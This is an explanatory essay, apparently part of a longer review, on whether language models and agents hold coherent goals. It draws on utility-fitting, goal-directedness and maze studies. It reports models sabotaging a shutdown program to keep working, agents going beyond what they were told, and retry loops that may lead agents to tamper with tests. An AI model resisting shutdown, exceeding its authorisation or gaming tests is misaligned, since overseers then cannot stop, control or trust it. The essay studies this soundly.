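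The models that contradicted themselves a lot were versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on something narrow, often to study misaligned AI. When asked 20 times who it was, GPT-4.1 always took the same position, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Across all the questions, the insecure-code version's score corresponds to about 2.4 positions. Another version, trained on facts that match the life of Adolf Hitler, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

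Training seems to have given this last model a tendency to bring up Hitler without connecting it to much else, much as an engineer might add one more behavior to a robot, so it would be misleading to say that the model has Hitler's goals. Some of these models also did worse at arithmetic problems, so part of their inconsistency could be general damage. In two models trained on politically slanted economics, mixing in ordinary training data brought consistency back to normal. Training can therefore make a model more or less coherent, depending on what it rewards.

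### Whether language models have utility functions

The main evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

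They then looked for a utility function that would explain these probabilities. In their model, the utility of an outcome x isn't a single number but varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

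The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

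This is good evidence of consistency, but not necessarily of values. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never make circular choices. Its choices would fit a utility function almost perfectly, but that wouldn't mean it cared about long descriptions.

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this result in *Randomness, Not Representation* by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again preferred some countries to others. When they added a "no preference" option in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

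GPT-4o may give neutral answers because it values all lives equally, because training taught it to say so, or because it has what Thornley calls preferential gaps. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a model can produce a detailed ranking even if it gives neutral answers when allowed to.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of a survey question's options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Asking a model to explain itself before rating job applicants' cover letters could also change its ratings.

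Graham and colleagues summarize three studies from 2026 that raise further doubts. Ajayi and colleagues changed the options in controlled ways and found that models at every level of capability often broke the rule that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks, which is the most damaging of these results for using a fitted utility function to predict what an agent will do.

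One finding in *Utility Engineering* itself fits poorly with coherence over time. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly with delay at first and then more slowly. This curve also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers stressed that such models give considerable weight to the distant future, but an agent that always discounts this way from the present moment will change its mind just because time has passed.

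Suppose GPT-4o values a payment t months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t. It then prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in a month, which is worth only $958 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth $294 and $319, so it prefers the larger one. After a year, it would prefer the smaller one again and might pay to switch. The experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would reverse its preference this way.

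The study also looked for the intermediate aims Omohundro predicted. More capable models were less willing to have their preferences changed, as he would expect. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and they were not consistently more or less drawn to other kinds of power. The models were answering questions about imagined outcomes, and the researchers say these answers don't show that current models resist changes to their values.

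### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may have a clear goal and still not try very hard to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what their abilities should have allowed. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

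In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only job, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in this task. With five blocks to choose from, a random tower averages 15 cm. If careful measuring would give 17 cm but the model's towers average 16.2 cm, the model achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random, for a score of 60%.

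The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed by this standard. All eight measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell short of its full abilities.

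The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable. But a model that fails to use an ability isn't always incoherent. Training may have taught these models to keep their answers short, and a model that skips measurements could be consistently giving up some accuracy for a shorter answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

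Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes that it could see in full. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was heading for the goal rather than repeating favorite movements.

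When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the door was gone but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it toward the key. Keys are usually useful in games, so the model may have learned something like "get the key" as well as "reach the goal". The CoinRun agents, which kept running to the right after the coin had moved, had a more serious version of this problem. GPT-OSS-20B ignored the useless key most of the time and almost always reached the goal.

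Probes of the model's activations found a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in words, its activations contained less of the map and more about the next move. So the model seems to represent its goal, at least while it is deciding what to do.

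### Agents that don't stop

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent has to keep one aim through many actions, failed tests and changes of approach. Agents therefore show robustly goal-directed behavior, and much more of it than any robot in the earlier sections. Long tasks don't generally make them lose track of what they are doing. This is consistent with the Hot Mess study, whose ratio describes only the errors that remain.

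Some agents have the opposite problem. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In some, they kept going beyond what they had been told to do, or treated routine instructions as permission for things nobody had approved. OpenAI suggested that excessive persistence might be a harmless explanation for some of this behavior, but it had not found a satisfying explanation.

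An agent might behave this way because it is trying too hard to finish its task, or because it has a goal of its own that outlasts the task. A single incident usually fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the task and see which behavior persists. If the agent is only trying to finish, it should stop acting against an obstacle once the work is done or the user cancels it. An agent with a lasting goal should keep pushing toward the same outcome during unrelated tasks, including some that the outcome hinders.

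Experiments on shutdown come close to such a test. In one, described by Graham and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program so that they could keep working. Although this looks like self-preservation, persistence at the task is a simpler explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. If the models had wanted above all to stay on, clearer instructions should not have made so much difference, unless the models were hiding what they wanted.

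That is only partly reassuring, because until a task is done, an agent that wants to finish it has the reason Omohundro described to resist interruption. This hardly matters for a ten-minute task, but it matters more for one that takes several days. An instruction such as "keep this website running" has no natural end, so an agent can get a lasting goal from its user even if training didn't give it one.

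### What the surrounding program adds

Some of an agent's persistence comes from the program around the model. A model normally carries nothing over from one run to the next except what this program shows it. The program can save notes, keep a list of unfinished steps, test the results and send the model back to try again. The sequencer did much the same job for the coffee-delivering robot Alfred. A task list also keeps an agent from abandoning one half-finished job for another, as the margin for switching kept the animal from going back and forth between food and water.

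The studies above measured little of this. Everitt and colleagues tested models without such support, although they cite work in which agents performed better when a goal was divided into smaller ones with detailed instructions. Hägele and colleagues ran the software repairs in a simple loop that gave the model a command line and at most 250 messages. These results are therefore better evidence about models than about well-equipped agents.

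They did measure the effect of combining repeated attempts, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30 has an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%.

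Averaging several attempts works for answers but seldom for actions, because an action such as deleting a customer's files takes effect the first time. An agent needs to catch each mistake before it does any damage, or at least while someone can still undo the damage.

Checks and retries can greatly improve an agent's success rate on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If the program detects every mistake and allows one retry for each, the figure rises to 99%. If it detects only half of them, the figure is about 60%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can undo them, so real agents will usually gain less.

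Retrying does not correct an error that an agent makes every time. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again, and a program that keeps making it retry will make it pursue the wrong goal more persistently. A program that repeats until a test passes may also lead an agent to tamper with the test. In both cases, the agent and program together behave more consistently without getting closer to what the user wanted.

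The surrounding program can also store a goal for much longer than a single run of the model. If it keeps a task list for months and shows it to the model every morning, the agent has a lasting goal even if the model itself has none. Such a goal is at least easy to find and change, since anyone with access can read the list and delete items.
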